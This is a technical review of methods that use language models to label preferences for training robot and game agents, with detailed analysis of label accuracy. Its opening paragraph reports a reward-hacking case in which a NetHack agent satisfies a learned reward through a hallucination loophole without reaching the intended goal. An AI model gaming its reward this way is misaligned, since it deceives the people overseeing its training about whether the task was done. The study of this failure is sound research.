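In one task, the agent learned to exploit a loophole. It had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, and the game gave a reward only on success. When Klissarov and colleagues added the learned reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made progress on the task without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mould and eat the corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. If a nearby monster looked like the oracle, the game counted the task as complete.

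An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not find this trick. When the prompt was reworded with nearly the same meaning, an agent trained on the combined reward went down the dungeon as intended. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for the problem that two rewards can each lead to sensible behaviour separately but not when added together. Some of the robot methods below also add a learned reward to an existing one.

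### Comparisons against other uses of a language model

Motif did not test whether preference labels were the best way to get a reward from a language model. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways: preference labels, direct scores from 0 to 5, reward functions written as code, and the similarity between embeddings (numerical representations) of an observation and a goal. The tests used difficult web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and the three Meta-World tasks from RL-VLM-F.

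Only preference labels gave a useful reward in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse on NetHack, and embeddings did worst overall. Code could match preferences on Meta-World, but only with a strong model and extra help:

| Source of the Meta-World reward | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code from positions, Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
| Code from positions, Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge of the task's functions | 10% |
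| Code from positions, GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| Code from positions, GPT-4o | Background knowledge of the task's functions | 76% |
| Code from images, GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code from images, GPT-4o | An expert demonstration | 79% |
| Preferences from images, PaliGemma | None | 72% |

PaliGemma is a small open vision-language model, so preferences worked with a much weaker labeller. However, the Meta-World labels came from images, so the study did not test text comparisons on a robot. Its results support text comparisons for games and web pages, and comparisons in general for robot arms.

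Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose actions directly, but this matched the preference method only on the web tasks. In a separate quiz, the language models were poor at picking which of two observations would follow an action, or which of two actions had led to an observation, which may explain the shortfall on the other tasks. A labeller does not need this knowledge, since it can recognise that an open drawer is better than a closed one without knowing which motor command opens it.

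The text labeller must still understand the notation. In one test, the team changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, and the resulting reward barely tracked good play until the prompt explained the new code. A list of robot coordinates is also unfamiliar notation, and every method in the rest of this section uses part of its prompt or template to explain what the numbers mean.

### Ten steps of coordinates

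Tu and colleagues applied text comparisons to robot arms with RL-SaLLM-F. It keeps PEBBLE's training loop but replaces the scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. The tasks include Button Press from Meta-World.

1. The program draws two segments of ten time steps from the replay buffer. For each, it writes out the position of the gripper and the position of the button at every step, then the target, which is where the button should end up. Each position is three numbers.
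2. The prompt states the goal, explains the three kinds of position, and asks whether the segments differ in achieving the goal and which does better. The model writes an analysis and then answers 1, 2 or 0, where 0 means "unsure" or "no significant difference".
3. The program asks again with the segments in the opposite order. It keeps the label only if the model picks the same segment both times. This is the swapped-order check.
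4. If the pair passes, the program asks the model to write a new ten-step segment that does better than the one it preferred. It stores the new segment as the winner of a second pair.

Tu and colleagues print one complete example, in which the goal is to press a button. In the first segment, the gripper starts 0.36 units from the button and drifts to 0.39. In the second, it starts 0.51 units away and moves to within 0.49. GPT-4o-mini chose the second segment in both presentation orders because the gripper was approaching the button. A judge who cared about closeness would choose the first, and the goal doesn't specify which criterion to use. Tu and colleagues call this problem query ambiguity.

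The model's written analysis was also partly wrong. It criticised the first segment because the gripper's x-coordinate was well below the button's, but that gap was never more than 0.09, compared with about 0.36 in the second segment. The pair still passed the swapped-order check. Agreement between the two answers shows that the order of the segments did not decide the label, but the model can make the same mistake in both orders.

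The check discarded between 34% and 38% of pairs on the four tasks for which Tu and colleagues give figures, which left a somewhat more accurate set of labels. They also tried keeping the inconsistent pairs as ties, but this produced a worse reward model. A tie trains the reward model to rate the two segments as equally good, whereas an inconsistent answer may only mean that the labeller could not distinguish them.

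### Imagined trajectories

The fourth step deals with a shortage of good examples early in training. Both segments usually show an arm that gets nowhere near the button, so even a correct label gives little information about what success looks like. In this step, the language model can describe success before the robot achieves it.

The prompt gives the first position of the preferred segment and asks the model to continue in the same format, with the gripper moving smoothly to the button and then pushing it to the target. The program checks the length and format of the reply, converts the coordinates back into states, and pairs the imagined segment with the real one. It assumes the imagined segment is better, without asking the model to compare the two.

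The robot might not be able to perform this motion. In the printed example, the real gripper ended about 0.04 units from where it started, but the imagined one would have to move 0.51 units in the same number of steps just to reach the button. Tu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the imagined segment only trains the reward model. It never enters the replay buffer, so the policy doesn't learn from it that such a large movement is possible.

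The argument depends on the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the sum of each segment's state scores. A label favouring the imagined segment therefore raises the scores of its states, including those with the gripper at the button and the button at its target. The sum does not depend on how the gripper got from one state to the next. The agent then has to find a physically possible route to the high-scoring states.

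Physically impossible trajectories could still mislead the reward model in RL-SaLLM-F. Each state contains the positions from the previous time step as well as the current one, so an impossible leap is visible within a single state, and the reward model could learn to reward the leap itself. If the button moved before the gripper arrived, the model would also learn to reward states that the robot cannot reach. This may be why Tu and colleagues ask in the prompt for the button to obey the laws of physics, even though they say that the trajectories need not.

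Tu and colleagues checked the quality of the imagined segments by scoring them with the true reward. On average, the imagined segments scored higher than the real segments that the language model had preferred, and about as high as or higher than those that the scripted teacher preferred. The method did best on the tasks where the imagined segments were best. The team also tried generating the segments with a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to continue recorded trajectories. After training on 30 expert recordings, it often did worse than the language model, which was given no expert recordings.

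### Results on eight tasks

The experiments covered eight Meta-World tasks: pressing a button, opening and closing a drawer, opening and unlocking a door, opening a window, pulling a handle and reaching a point. Positions varied between episodes. Each run lasted 500,000 steps and allowed 2,000 queries, in batches of 20 every 5,000 steps. Each result is the average of five runs.

RL-SaLLM-F did about as well overall as PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. On Button Press and Drawer Open, it also matched an agent trained directly on the true reward, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE on some other tasks. Tu and colleagues report final success rates for six tasks, which average 75% and range from 57% for the handle task to 90% for opening the door.

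Both methods made the same number of queries but got different numbers of labels. On Button Press, the swapped-order check left about 1,270 real pairs, and each could add an imagined pair, giving up to about 2,500 labels. The scripted teacher's 2,000 labels were all correct by its own standard, but they compared only behaviour that the robot had already produced. Imagined segments gave the reward model examples of a completed task from the start, which may explain how this method kept up with the scripted teacher despite its many wrong labels.

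Tu and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one component at a time, and the results support the same conclusion. Without imagined segments, success rates were notably poor, even with the swapped-order check. With imagined segments but no labels on real pairs, performance rose quickly but often became unstable later. Removing the swapped-order check reduced performance less. Most of the method's success therefore came from the language model's description of the goal, while the labels on real behaviour mainly kept later training stable.

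Tu and colleagues also ran Drawer Open with the larger GPT-4o, which improved the labels, the imagined segments and the final policy but cost about 20 times as much per token. Outside Meta-World, they tried three tasks in which the agent moves a ball through a maze. RL-SaLLM-F averaged 39 and PEBBLE averaged 37, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Logs from legged robots and robot hands

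A few coordinates can describe the final position in a button-pressing task. A gait is harder to describe because its quality depends on timing, balance and which feet touch the ground. Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) used text labels in *LAPP* for four-legged robots and for robot hands with up to 52 dimensions of control.

For walking on flat ground, the language model receives a log of the commanded speed, the body's actual speed and rotation, its height and tilt, and the contacts between the feet and the ground. Jian and colleagues chose numbers over video because they found that models such as GPT-4o did not understand video in fine detail and were slow and expensive to run on it. Each query contains five pairs so that the instructions are repeated less often.

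The standard for judging attempts can change during training. At first, the robot may fall over in every attempt, and the labels should favour the one in which it almost stands. Later, they should favour steady walking, and later still the requested gait. The prompt contains some criteria and an instruction to decide which ones matter at the current stage.

LAPP also changes the reward model. For simple walking, the model scores one state and action at a time, as in PEBBLE. Tasks such as controlling the rhythm of the steps cannot be judged from a single moment, so for these LAPP uses a transformer, a network that can process the whole sequence up to the current moment. Jian and colleagues also bring back the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made for people, but raise it from 10% to 15%.

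The robots learned specified gaits and step rhythms. One also learned a backflip, which neither hand-written rewards nor rewards written by a language model had achieved. But the labels did not do this alone. LAPP adds the learned reward $r_P$ to the reward $r_E$ that comes with the task:

$$r=\beta r_P+r_E$$

The weight $\beta$ is 1 for most tasks and 50 for the backflip, where some terms of the task's own reward are very large. LAPP therefore refines an existing reward rather than replacing it.

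*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested LAPP's labels without the task's reward. It trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, to follow speed commands on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. The labels alone failed to produce a useful policy. The result comes from a competing method's paper, with GPT-5-mini as the labeller, but it is consistent with LAPP's decision to keep the task's reward.

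Chen and colleagues suspect that a single overall judgement is too hard for the language model, because one robot may follow the commanded speed better while another is steadier, and the model doesn't know how much each matters. MAPL has the model judge speed, stability and smoothness separately, and trains a separate output of the reward model on each set of labels. It then adds the three outputs with fixed weights, which on flat ground and hills are 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. On stairs and obstacles, the smoothness weight rises to 0.25 because stumbling matters more there.

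On 100 pairs, a single overall judgement agreed with the expert-designed reward 63% of the time. Labels from separate prompts, each asked several times, agreed 88% of the time on speed, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. The overall figure is not directly comparable with the other three, since each separate label had to match only one part of the expert reward, but the separate figures show that the model judged smoothness much better than stability. A single overall label combines these judgements, so the more reliable ones can't be separated from the less reliable ones.

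MAPL also rewards improvement. If $\sigma(s_t)$ is the weighted score of the current state, the agent receives

$$r_t=\sigma(s_t)-\sigma(s_{t-1})$$

With 500 labelled pairs per reward model, policies trained with MAPL followed speed commands at least as well as those trained with the expert-designed reward on all four terrains, and better on some. Without the subtraction, MAPL learned more slowly and performed much worse at the end of training. Adding the subtraction to LAPP did not fix its poor performance and often made training stall or become unstable.

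MAPL removes the ten-term expert reward, but somebody still had to choose the three qualities and their weights. The prompts also contain fairly specific judgements, such as that stumbling should usually outweigh a small difference in smoothness. Changing the weights within a reasonable range had little effect as long as speed and stability counted for more than smoothness, so MAPL takes less tuning than the usual reward design.

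### Several objectives in one instruction

A user may also want to change the balance between objectives. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) tried this with traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. Unlike in MAPL, the language model gives a single overall label. The instruction names the objectives and the desired balance, and the model assesses each scene against them before comparing the two scenes.

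A template turns the simulator's numbers into sentences that describe which traffic has a green light, how dense the traffic and queues are in each lane, how many vehicles passed in the last five seconds and how much carbon they emitted. The labelling task is fairly easy because the text already gives the quantities that a hand-written reward would use, vehicles passed and carbon emitted. The model does not have to infer them from the behaviour and only has to weigh one against the other.

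In the first experiment, the instruction was to reduce emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. The resulting controller did better than agents that only maximised traffic flow or only minimised emissions. It did slightly worse than an agent trained on a weighted sum of the two, emitting about 65 grams of carbon per second compared with 60, at a similar traffic flow. The team had found the best weights by training with nine different settings and looking at the results.

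In the second experiment, two directions with equal traffic competed for the same lights. With a prompt for balance, about half of the vehicles that got through were travelling north–south. This share rose to 58% with a prompt to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses, and to 77% with a prompt for high north–south flow because there might be emergency vehicles. The wording changed the policy as intended, but the prompts did not specify these percentages. A user who needs a particular balance would have to try several wordings, much as an engineer tries several weights.

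### Pooling several judges

MAPL repeats each question and takes the most common answer. PrefCLM, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, pools different judges instead. Each language model receives a short description of the task and a simplified outline of the simulator's variables, then writes a program that scores a whole segment. Even when GPT-4o writes all the programs, they use different criteria and weight them differently.

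Once written, the programs can score any number of segments without another call to a language model. They resemble the reward code that other systems write, but each program can process a whole segment, for example to check whether the movement was smooth. It also only has to produce a comparison. A separate reward model then learns from the comparisons in the usual way.

To combine the scores, PrefCLM uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for merging evidence from several sources that allows each source to be partly undecided. Suppose a program gives the two segments shares $\hat\rho^0$ and $\hat\rho^1$ of its total score. Its indecision $u$ and its belief in each segment are

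$$u=\varphi\,(1-|\hat\rho^0-\hat\rho^1|),\qquad m(\sigma^i)=\hat\rho^i(1-u)$$

where $\varphi$, set to 0.3 in the experiments, limits how undecided a program can be. A program that splits its score 60–40 has an indecision of 0.24 and beliefs of 0.46 and 0.30. One that splits it 10–90 has an indecision of only 0.06 and beliefs of 0.09 and 0.85.

The theory then multiplies compatible beliefs, drops conflicting ones and rescales the rest. If two programs favour the first segment 60–40 and a third favours the second 90–10, a majority vote chooses the first. PrefCLM chooses the second, because the third program's stronger preference brings the pooled belief to 78% for the second, 21% for the first and 1% undecided.

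This helps only if the confident program is right. In tests on Walker and Button Press, pooling beliefs led to better policies than majority voting. Performance improved as the number of programs rose from one to three to ten, but hardly at all from ten to twenty. The calculation treats the programs as independent sources, but programs from the same model may share a misunderstanding, which adding more of them will not correct.

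Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM with ten programs on three DMControl and three Meta-World tasks. It matched the scripted teacher on most of them and beat it on Button Press and Door Unlock. It fell behind on Quadruped and Drawer Open, where having an expert label 15 pairs and discarding the programs that disagreed with the expert helped. The Cheetah trained with PrefCLM earned slightly less true reward than the one trained with the scripted teacher, but it ran on both legs while the other hopped on its back leg. As with the one-legged Walker, the true reward had no term for how natural the gait looked.

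PrefCLM can also revise its programs in response to comments. In a study with ten people, a robot arm carried a spoon to each participant's mouth. Participants first described how they wanted to be fed. They then watched the robot at three points during training and commented each time, for instance that the path was too direct. They rated the final behaviour as more satisfying and better suited to them than the behaviour of a similar system that used a single program.

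### Text and images together

Text and images leave out different information, so a labeller could use both. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the coordinates to a language model and selected frames to a vision-language model. These include the first and last frames, moments when the robot nearly stops, abrupt changes of direction, and the boundaries between phases of the movement.

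Each model judges the pair several times with the order shuffled, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 each time. The program takes the most common answer, then averages the mean confidence score of the answers that agree with it and the share of answers that agree. If four out of five answers agree and their mean confidence is 0.7, the result is $(0.7+0.8)/2=0.75$.

The program then combines the two verdicts using four rules:

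- If text and images agree and at least one is confident, it accepts their answer.
- If they disagree and the frames look very different, it favours a confident verdict from the images.
- If they disagree and one movement is much jerkier than the other, it favours a confident verdict from the text.
- If neither is confident, it records no preference.

These are matters of degree, so the program gives each rule a weight and finds the answer that violates the rules least overall, a technique called probabilistic soft logic.

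PRIMT also adds segments that the robot did not produce. Before training, a language model writes short programs for doing the task, and the simulator runs them from various starting positions, so the resulting trajectories are physically possible. PRIMT labels these trajectories like any others instead of assuming, as RL-SaLLM-F does, that they win. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption is misleading on harder tasks, where a language model cannot easily write a good trajectory number by number. In their tests, RL-SaLLM-F learned slowly at first on tasks from ManiSkill, a simulator with more complex states and actions than Meta-World.

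Later in training, the language model takes a preferred segment and spoils it. It picks a step that seems to have decided the preference and changes it slightly, for example by delaying the gripper. If the text labeller agrees that the new version is worse, the pair trains the reward model with an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}=\sum_t H_t\log\!\big(1+e^{\hat r(s_t^{\text{cf}})-\hat r(s_t^{*})}\big)+\sum_t(1-H_t)\big(\hat r(s_t^{*})-\hat r(s_t^{\text{cf}})\big)^2$$

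Here $s^*$ is the original, $s^{\text{cf}}$ is the spoiled copy, and $H_t$ is 1 at edited steps and 0 elsewhere. The first term pushes the original's reward above the copy's at the edited steps, and the second keeps their rewards equal at all other steps. An ordinary label covers the whole segment, so these terms add information about which moment mattered. The method relies on the language model choosing the right moment. In reality, a delayed grip would also change what follows, but the copy leaves most of the later steps unchanged.

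PRIMT outperformed RL-VLM-F, RL-SaLLM-F and PrefCLM on two locomotion and six manipulation tasks. Overall, it performed nearly as well as a scripted teacher, and it did better than the teacher at sweeping a block into a hole and inserting a peg. GPT-4o was the labeller throughout. In further tests on Door Open and on picking up an object, the starting trajectories mainly sped up early learning, while the spoiled copies raised final performance.

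How the verdicts were combined mattered a great deal. The policies were poor when Wang and colleagues gave one model both the coordinates and the frames and asked for a single label. Performance also dropped sharply when they replaced the four rules with simply choosing the more confident verdict. The experiments don't show how much the second input adds, because none of the five ablations removes only the text or only the images, and PRIMT's lead over the single-input methods could come partly from its extra trajectories.

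### Choosing between text and images

Labelling from text requires more information about the robot and its surroundings than labelling from images, which needs only a camera. RL-SaLLM-F needs the positions of the gripper, the object and the target at every step, and PrefCLM needs an outline of the simulator's variables. A real robot arm would need some way to track the objects, and Tu and colleagues suggest obtaining their coordinates from calibrated cameras. Legged robots need less of this, since LAPP's log mostly describes the robot's own body and there is no object to locate.

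Text and images also omit different information. A list of positions reduces each object to a point, so it cannot show the shape of a cloth, an obstacle between the gripper and a handle, or whether the fingers have a firm grip. Wang and colleagues warn in PRIMT that language models may hallucinate key events when they have to infer such details from numbers. Images show these details directly. But a photograph cannot show whether a robot is walking at exactly the required 0.8 metres per second, which can be checked from two numbers in a log.

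Few experiments fairly compare labelling from text with labelling from images. Tu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F on Drawer Open with GPT-4o, a visible arm and random starting positions, otherwise using the settings of their own method, RL-SaLLM-F. The gripper found the handle but did not pull the drawer open. This adds to the evidence that RL-VLM-F's original results depended on hiding the arm and fixing the starting positions. It is weaker evidence against using images, because RL-SaLLM-F also learned from imagined segments and did badly on other tasks without them.

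Tu and colleagues describe image queries as expensive, but the published costs do not show that text is cheaper:

| Method | What the labeller receives | Labeller | Comparisons per run | Model fees per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-SaLLM-F | Coordinates | GPT-4o-mini | 2,000 | $2.19 |
| RL-VLM-F, rerun by Ni and colleagues | Images | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5,000 on Meta-World | $0.79 |
| Traffic control | Sentences | GPT-4.1 nano | About 20,000 | $0.10–0.20 |

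The models and prices differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the input. It does show that coordinates take many tokens. RL-SaLLM-F used about 8.2 million tokens per run, or 4,100 for each pair, because a ten-step segment contains more than 60 numbers and the model reads each pair twice and writes an analysis each time. The cost fell to $1.63 without imagined segments, and to $1.75 without the swapped-order check.

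Zhao and colleagues' token count for the traffic task is probably too low. They report 1 to 2 million tokens for about 20,000 labels, or at most 100 tokens per label, and a lane-by-lane description of two junctions would take more than that. They also discarded 44% of the labels because these indicated no preference, so each usable label took nearly twice as many tokens as each query.

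## Measuring label accuracy against the true reward

In a simulator, researchers can check a language model's labels against those of the scripted teacher. Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree. Published figures range from 48%, slightly worse than guessing, to 100%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of pairs and the method of counting rather than from differences between the models.

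### Counting agreements

Suppose the model gives label $y_i$ to pair $i$ and the scripted teacher gives $y_i^*$. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i=y_i^*]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they differ. The error rate is one minus the accuracy.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) define the error for each pair as the probability that its label is wrong, given the features of the two segments. The noise is uniform if this probability is the same for every pair, and feature-dependent if it varies with the segments. The overall error rate is the average over all pairs, so a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish the two kinds of noise. A labeller that is wrong at random on 30% of all pairs has the same accuracy as one that is always right on the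 easiest 40% and guesses on the other 60%.

Most labellers can also decline to choose, and researchers count those answers in different ways. When Ni and colleagues tested labels from single images, 41.6% were correct, 15.6% were incorrect and 42.8% expressed no preference. These results give three possible accuracies, depending on how the "no preference" answers are counted. The last column shows what a labeller would score by picking one of the three answers at random, if the scripted teacher always names a winner.

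| Treatment of "no preference" | Accuracy of Ni and colleagues' image labels | Accuracy of random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Left out | 72.7% | 50% |
| Counts as half right | 63.0% | 50% |

Accuracy calculated without the undecided answers reflects the labels that train the reward model, since RL-VLM-F and many later systems discard undecided pairs. But it doesn't show how many queries produced no label, and it favours a labeller that answers only when the choice is obvious.

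Measured accuracy also depends on how the scripted teacher treats ties. In RL-SaLLM-F, Tu and colleagues use a teacher that never declares a tie, so an "unsure" from the language model can never agree with it, even if the two segments are almost identical. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* has almost no ties either. For each task, it compared 100 images with one another in both orders and each image with itself. Only the 100 self-comparisons were ties, out of 10,000 comparisons in total. A labeller that always picks the first image is right on half of the other 9,900, so the chance level is 49.5%.

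A labeller can realistically reach 100% accuracy only against a teacher that always picks the option with the higher reward. If the teacher samples its answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, even a perfect labeller will sometimes disagree with it.

Small samples add uncertainty to measured accuracy. With 100 pairs, a labeller whose real accuracy is 60% will score between about 50% and 70% in most tests. With 10,000 independent pairs, it would usually score within about one point of 60%. But the 10,000 comparisons in the reward-shaping tests are not independent, because they reuse the same 100 images, which on Meta-World came from two runs of an expert policy. An accuracy a few points from chance could change with a different pair of runs.

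### The published figures

Tu and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini's labels on pairs that came up while their agents trained. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested two small open vision-language models, Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) on Meta-World and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) on Franka Kitchen. Li and colleagues replaced RL-VLM-F's labeller with Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, in three sizes. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare paths through a grid called Darkroom.

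| Labeller | Task | Source of the pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked once | Button Press | Agent in training | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, swapped-order check | Button Press | Agent in training | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, swapped-order check, imagined segments in training | Button Press | Agent in training | 72.3% |
| Same | Door Unlock | Agent in training | 71.7% |
| Same | Handle Pull | Agent in training | 67.7% |
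| Same | Door Open | Agent in training | 65.2% |
| Ovis2-16B | Button Press | Two expert runs | 59.4% |
| Ovis2-16B | Window Open | Two expert runs | 54.7% |
| Ovis2-16B | Door Open | Two expert runs | 48.5% |
| Ovis2-16B | Drawer Open | Two expert runs | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open a microwave | Three expert runs | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turn on a burner | Four expert runs | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Flip a light switch | Four expert runs | 60.4% |
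| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B / 32B / 72B | CartPole | Agent in training | 54.2% / 93.0% / 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B / 32B / 72B | Soccer | Agent in training | 53.7% / 64.4% / 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1, running code | Darkroom | Random pairs of paths | 100% |

The accuracy figures for Ovis2 and Qwen3-VL leave out "no preference" answers. Ovis2 almost never gave such answers, but Qwen3-VL gave them in 6% to 7% of comparisons. If they counted as wrong, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the microwave would fall from 75% to about 71%.

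The larger Qwen2.5-VL models made far more labelling errors on Soccer than on CartPole. The smallest model was close to guessing on both tasks, with error rates of 45.8% on CartPole and 46.3% on Soccer. The 32-billion-parameter model's error rates were 7.0% on CartPole and 35.6% on Soccer, and the largest model's were 0.8% and 29.6%. CartPole only requires the labeller to compare the angles of two poles, while Soccer requires it to judge distances in a three-dimensional scene where the goal sometimes hides the ball. Each model labelled pairs from the agent it was training, and Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so some of the difference between model sizes may come from differences in the pairs.

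Qwen3-VL did better in the kitchen than Ovis2 did on Meta-World, although it has half as many parameters and the kitchen is full of irrelevant objects. But its prompt also included the scoring rule, which compares the state of the target object first and, if that is the same in both images, how close the gripper is. Ovis2's prompt stated only the goal. Because the two sets of results differ in model, scene and instructions, they don't show which model labels more accurately.

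The Darkroom prompt went further and stated the whole reward function. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid and earns one point for each step it spends on the goal square. In Dong and colleagues' example, two 100-step paths score 68 and 71. GPT-4.1 wrote a short Python program to count the visits and labelled all 100 random pairs correctly. Several Qwen2.5 language models did poorly because they miscounted. A perfect score on 100 pairs is good evidence that the real accuracy is above about 97%, but the labeller only had to calculate the answer from the reward function it was given. Someone who can state the reward that precisely could give it to the agent directly and would not need preference labels.

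### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Two very different attempts are easier to rank than two similar ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted RL-VLM-F's image pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress between the two images. Progress is how far the drawer is open in the drawer task, how close the ball is to the goal in Soccer, and how close the cube is to the hole in Sweep Into. They then counted the correct, incorrect and undecided labels in each group.

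As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, while the shares of incorrect and undecided labels fell. The pattern was clearest and most consistent for CartPole, the drawer and Soccer. Across all pairs, the model gave more correct than incorrect labels on every task.

The overall accuracy is then an average over the groups, weighted by how many pairs fall into each:

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_b w_b\,a_b$$

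Here $w_b$ is the share of pairs in group $b$, and $a_b$ is the accuracy within that group. The same labeller can have a different overall accuracy depending on the mix of pairs. For example, a hypothetical labeller that is right on 55% of similar pairs and 90% of very different ones has an overall accuracy of 62% if four-fifths of the pairs are similar, and 83% if four-fifths are very different.

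Tu and colleagues' experiments contain a real example of this. They trained several versions of their system in which GPT-4o-mini judged each pair only once, with the same prompt. On Button Press, its accuracy was 58.2% when the reward model learned only from labels on real segments, and 63.1% when the reward model also learned from imagined segments. On Door Unlock, its accuracy was 66.3% when the reward model learned from both kinds of label, and 59.6% when it learned only from labels on imagined segments. The versions used the same labeller but trained different agents, which changed the segments available to compare.

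Tu and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. Better labels improve the reward model, the reward model improves the agent, and the agent then produces more varied behaviour that is easier to judge. Accuracy on Button Press therefore rose from 64.8% to 72.3% because imagined segments helped to train an agent whose behaviour was easier to rank, not because they made GPT-4o-mini a better judge. The loop should also work in reverse, since an agent that stays bad keeps producing pairs that are hard to rank. In the version with neither the check nor imagined segments, the agent performed poorly throughout and accuracy stayed low.

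Pairs from expert runs should be easier to label, because these runs cover the whole task and later frames usually show more progress. A labeller that can recognise progress at all should do well on them. This makes Ovis2's Meta-World results look worse than the accuracy figures alone would. On Button Press, it scored 59.4% on expert runs, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's 58.2% on runs by an untrained agent. The expert pairs are harder in one way, because each Meta-World run lasted 50 steps and reached the goal before the end. Some of the later frames may therefore look the same to a person, while the scoring rule still ranks one above the other based on tiny differences in distance.

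In PRIMT, which combines a text labeller with an image labeller, Wang and colleagues measured two kinds of difference separately. They took 200 pairs from Button Press and used labels from human experts as the standard. For images, they measured how different the selected frames look to CLIP. For text, they measured the difference in volatility, which is the average jerkiness of a movement:

$$V(\sigma)=\frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\lVert x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}\rVert$$

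Here $x_t$ is the state and action at step $t$. Each term is zero when they change at a constant rate and large when they change suddenly. The image labeller's accuracy generally rose with the visual difference, and the text labeller's rose with the difference in volatility. The 200 pairs were split into 20 groups averaging ten pairs each, so a single label could change the accuracy of an average-sized group by ten percentage points.

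PRIMT's labels also agreed with the scripted teacher more often than RL-VLM-F's did, and fewer of them were undecided. All the compared labellers used GPT-4o, with the same frames and prompts where their design allowed. When Wang and colleagues removed the trajectories that a language model had written before training, more labels were undecided even though the labelling method was unchanged, so the behaviour available for comparison again affected the result.

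Some papers also use "label accuracy" for how well the finished reward model ranks pairs. Tu and colleagues tested their reward models on a public set of recordings from an agent that succeeded half the time. The models agreed with the true ranking on 71% to 77% of pairs across three tasks, or 64% to 70% when trained without imagined segments. On Button Press, the reward model was 77.3% accurate, compared with 72.3% for the labels it was trained on. These figures come from different pairs, so they don't show that the model was more accurate than its labels, though this can happen because fitting many labels at once averages out some errors.

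### What the swapped-order check does to accuracy

Suppose each of the two answers in a swapped-order check is right with probability $a$, and that an error in one order makes an error in the other no more likely. Both answers are right with probability $a^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2$. In the remaining cases they contradict each other, and the program discards the pair. The accuracy on the pairs it keeps is therefore

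$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2}$$

With $a=0.582$, this is $0.339/(0.339+0.175)$, or 66.0%. Tu and colleagues observed 64.8% on Button Press, so the errors seem close to independent.

The share of discarded pairs suggests that the labeller's errors are not independent. Independent errors would produce contradictions on $2a(1-a)$ of pairs, where $a$ is the labeller's accuracy. For a labeller this weak, that is close to half, but the check in the full method discarded only 34% to 38% of pairs.

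A more general formula doesn't need the assumption. When two answers contradict each other, one of them is right and the other is wrong. If a share $d$ of pairs is contradictory and the kept pairs have accuracy $c$, the average accuracy of all the answers is $a=c(1-d)+d/2$. Rearranging gives

$$c=\frac{a-d/2}{1-d}$$

The table shows the results of both formulas for the four tasks for which Tu and colleagues report discards. The starting accuracy comes from the version of their system that uses imagined segments but not the check.

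| Task | Accuracy without the check | Pairs discarded | Expected on kept pairs if errors are independent | Expected from the share discarded | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 63.1% | 36.7% | 74.5% | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Door Open | 60.1% | 37.9% | 69.4% | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Door Unlock | 66.3% | 34.1% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 71.7% |
| Handle Pull | 61.1% | 37.4% | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.7% |

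The second formula comes closer on all four tasks. Neither formula can be exact here, because the versions with and without the check trained different agents and so labelled different pairs, and because some pairs were discarded for an "unsure" answer rather than a contradiction. Still, assuming independence gives too high an accuracy on every task. GPT-4o-mini tends to repeat a mistake when it sees the same pair in the other order.

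Out of every 1,000 Button Press pairs, the check discards 367 and keeps 458 correct labels and 175 incorrect ones. If the program had kept a single answer for each discarded pair, about half of those answers would have been correct, so the check removes about as many correct labels as incorrect ones. Accuracy rises because the check removes these near-random answers, not because the model learns anything from the second question.

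For this reason, accuracy on kept pairs means little without the share discarded. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* asked about every pair in both orders but kept contradictory answers, so its totals limit how many pairs could have passed the check. In an extreme case, Ovis2 chose the first image in only 639 of 10,000 comparisons on Window Open. A pair passes only if the model chooses the first image in one order and the second image in the other, so at most 639 of the 4,950 distinct pairs (13%) could have passed.

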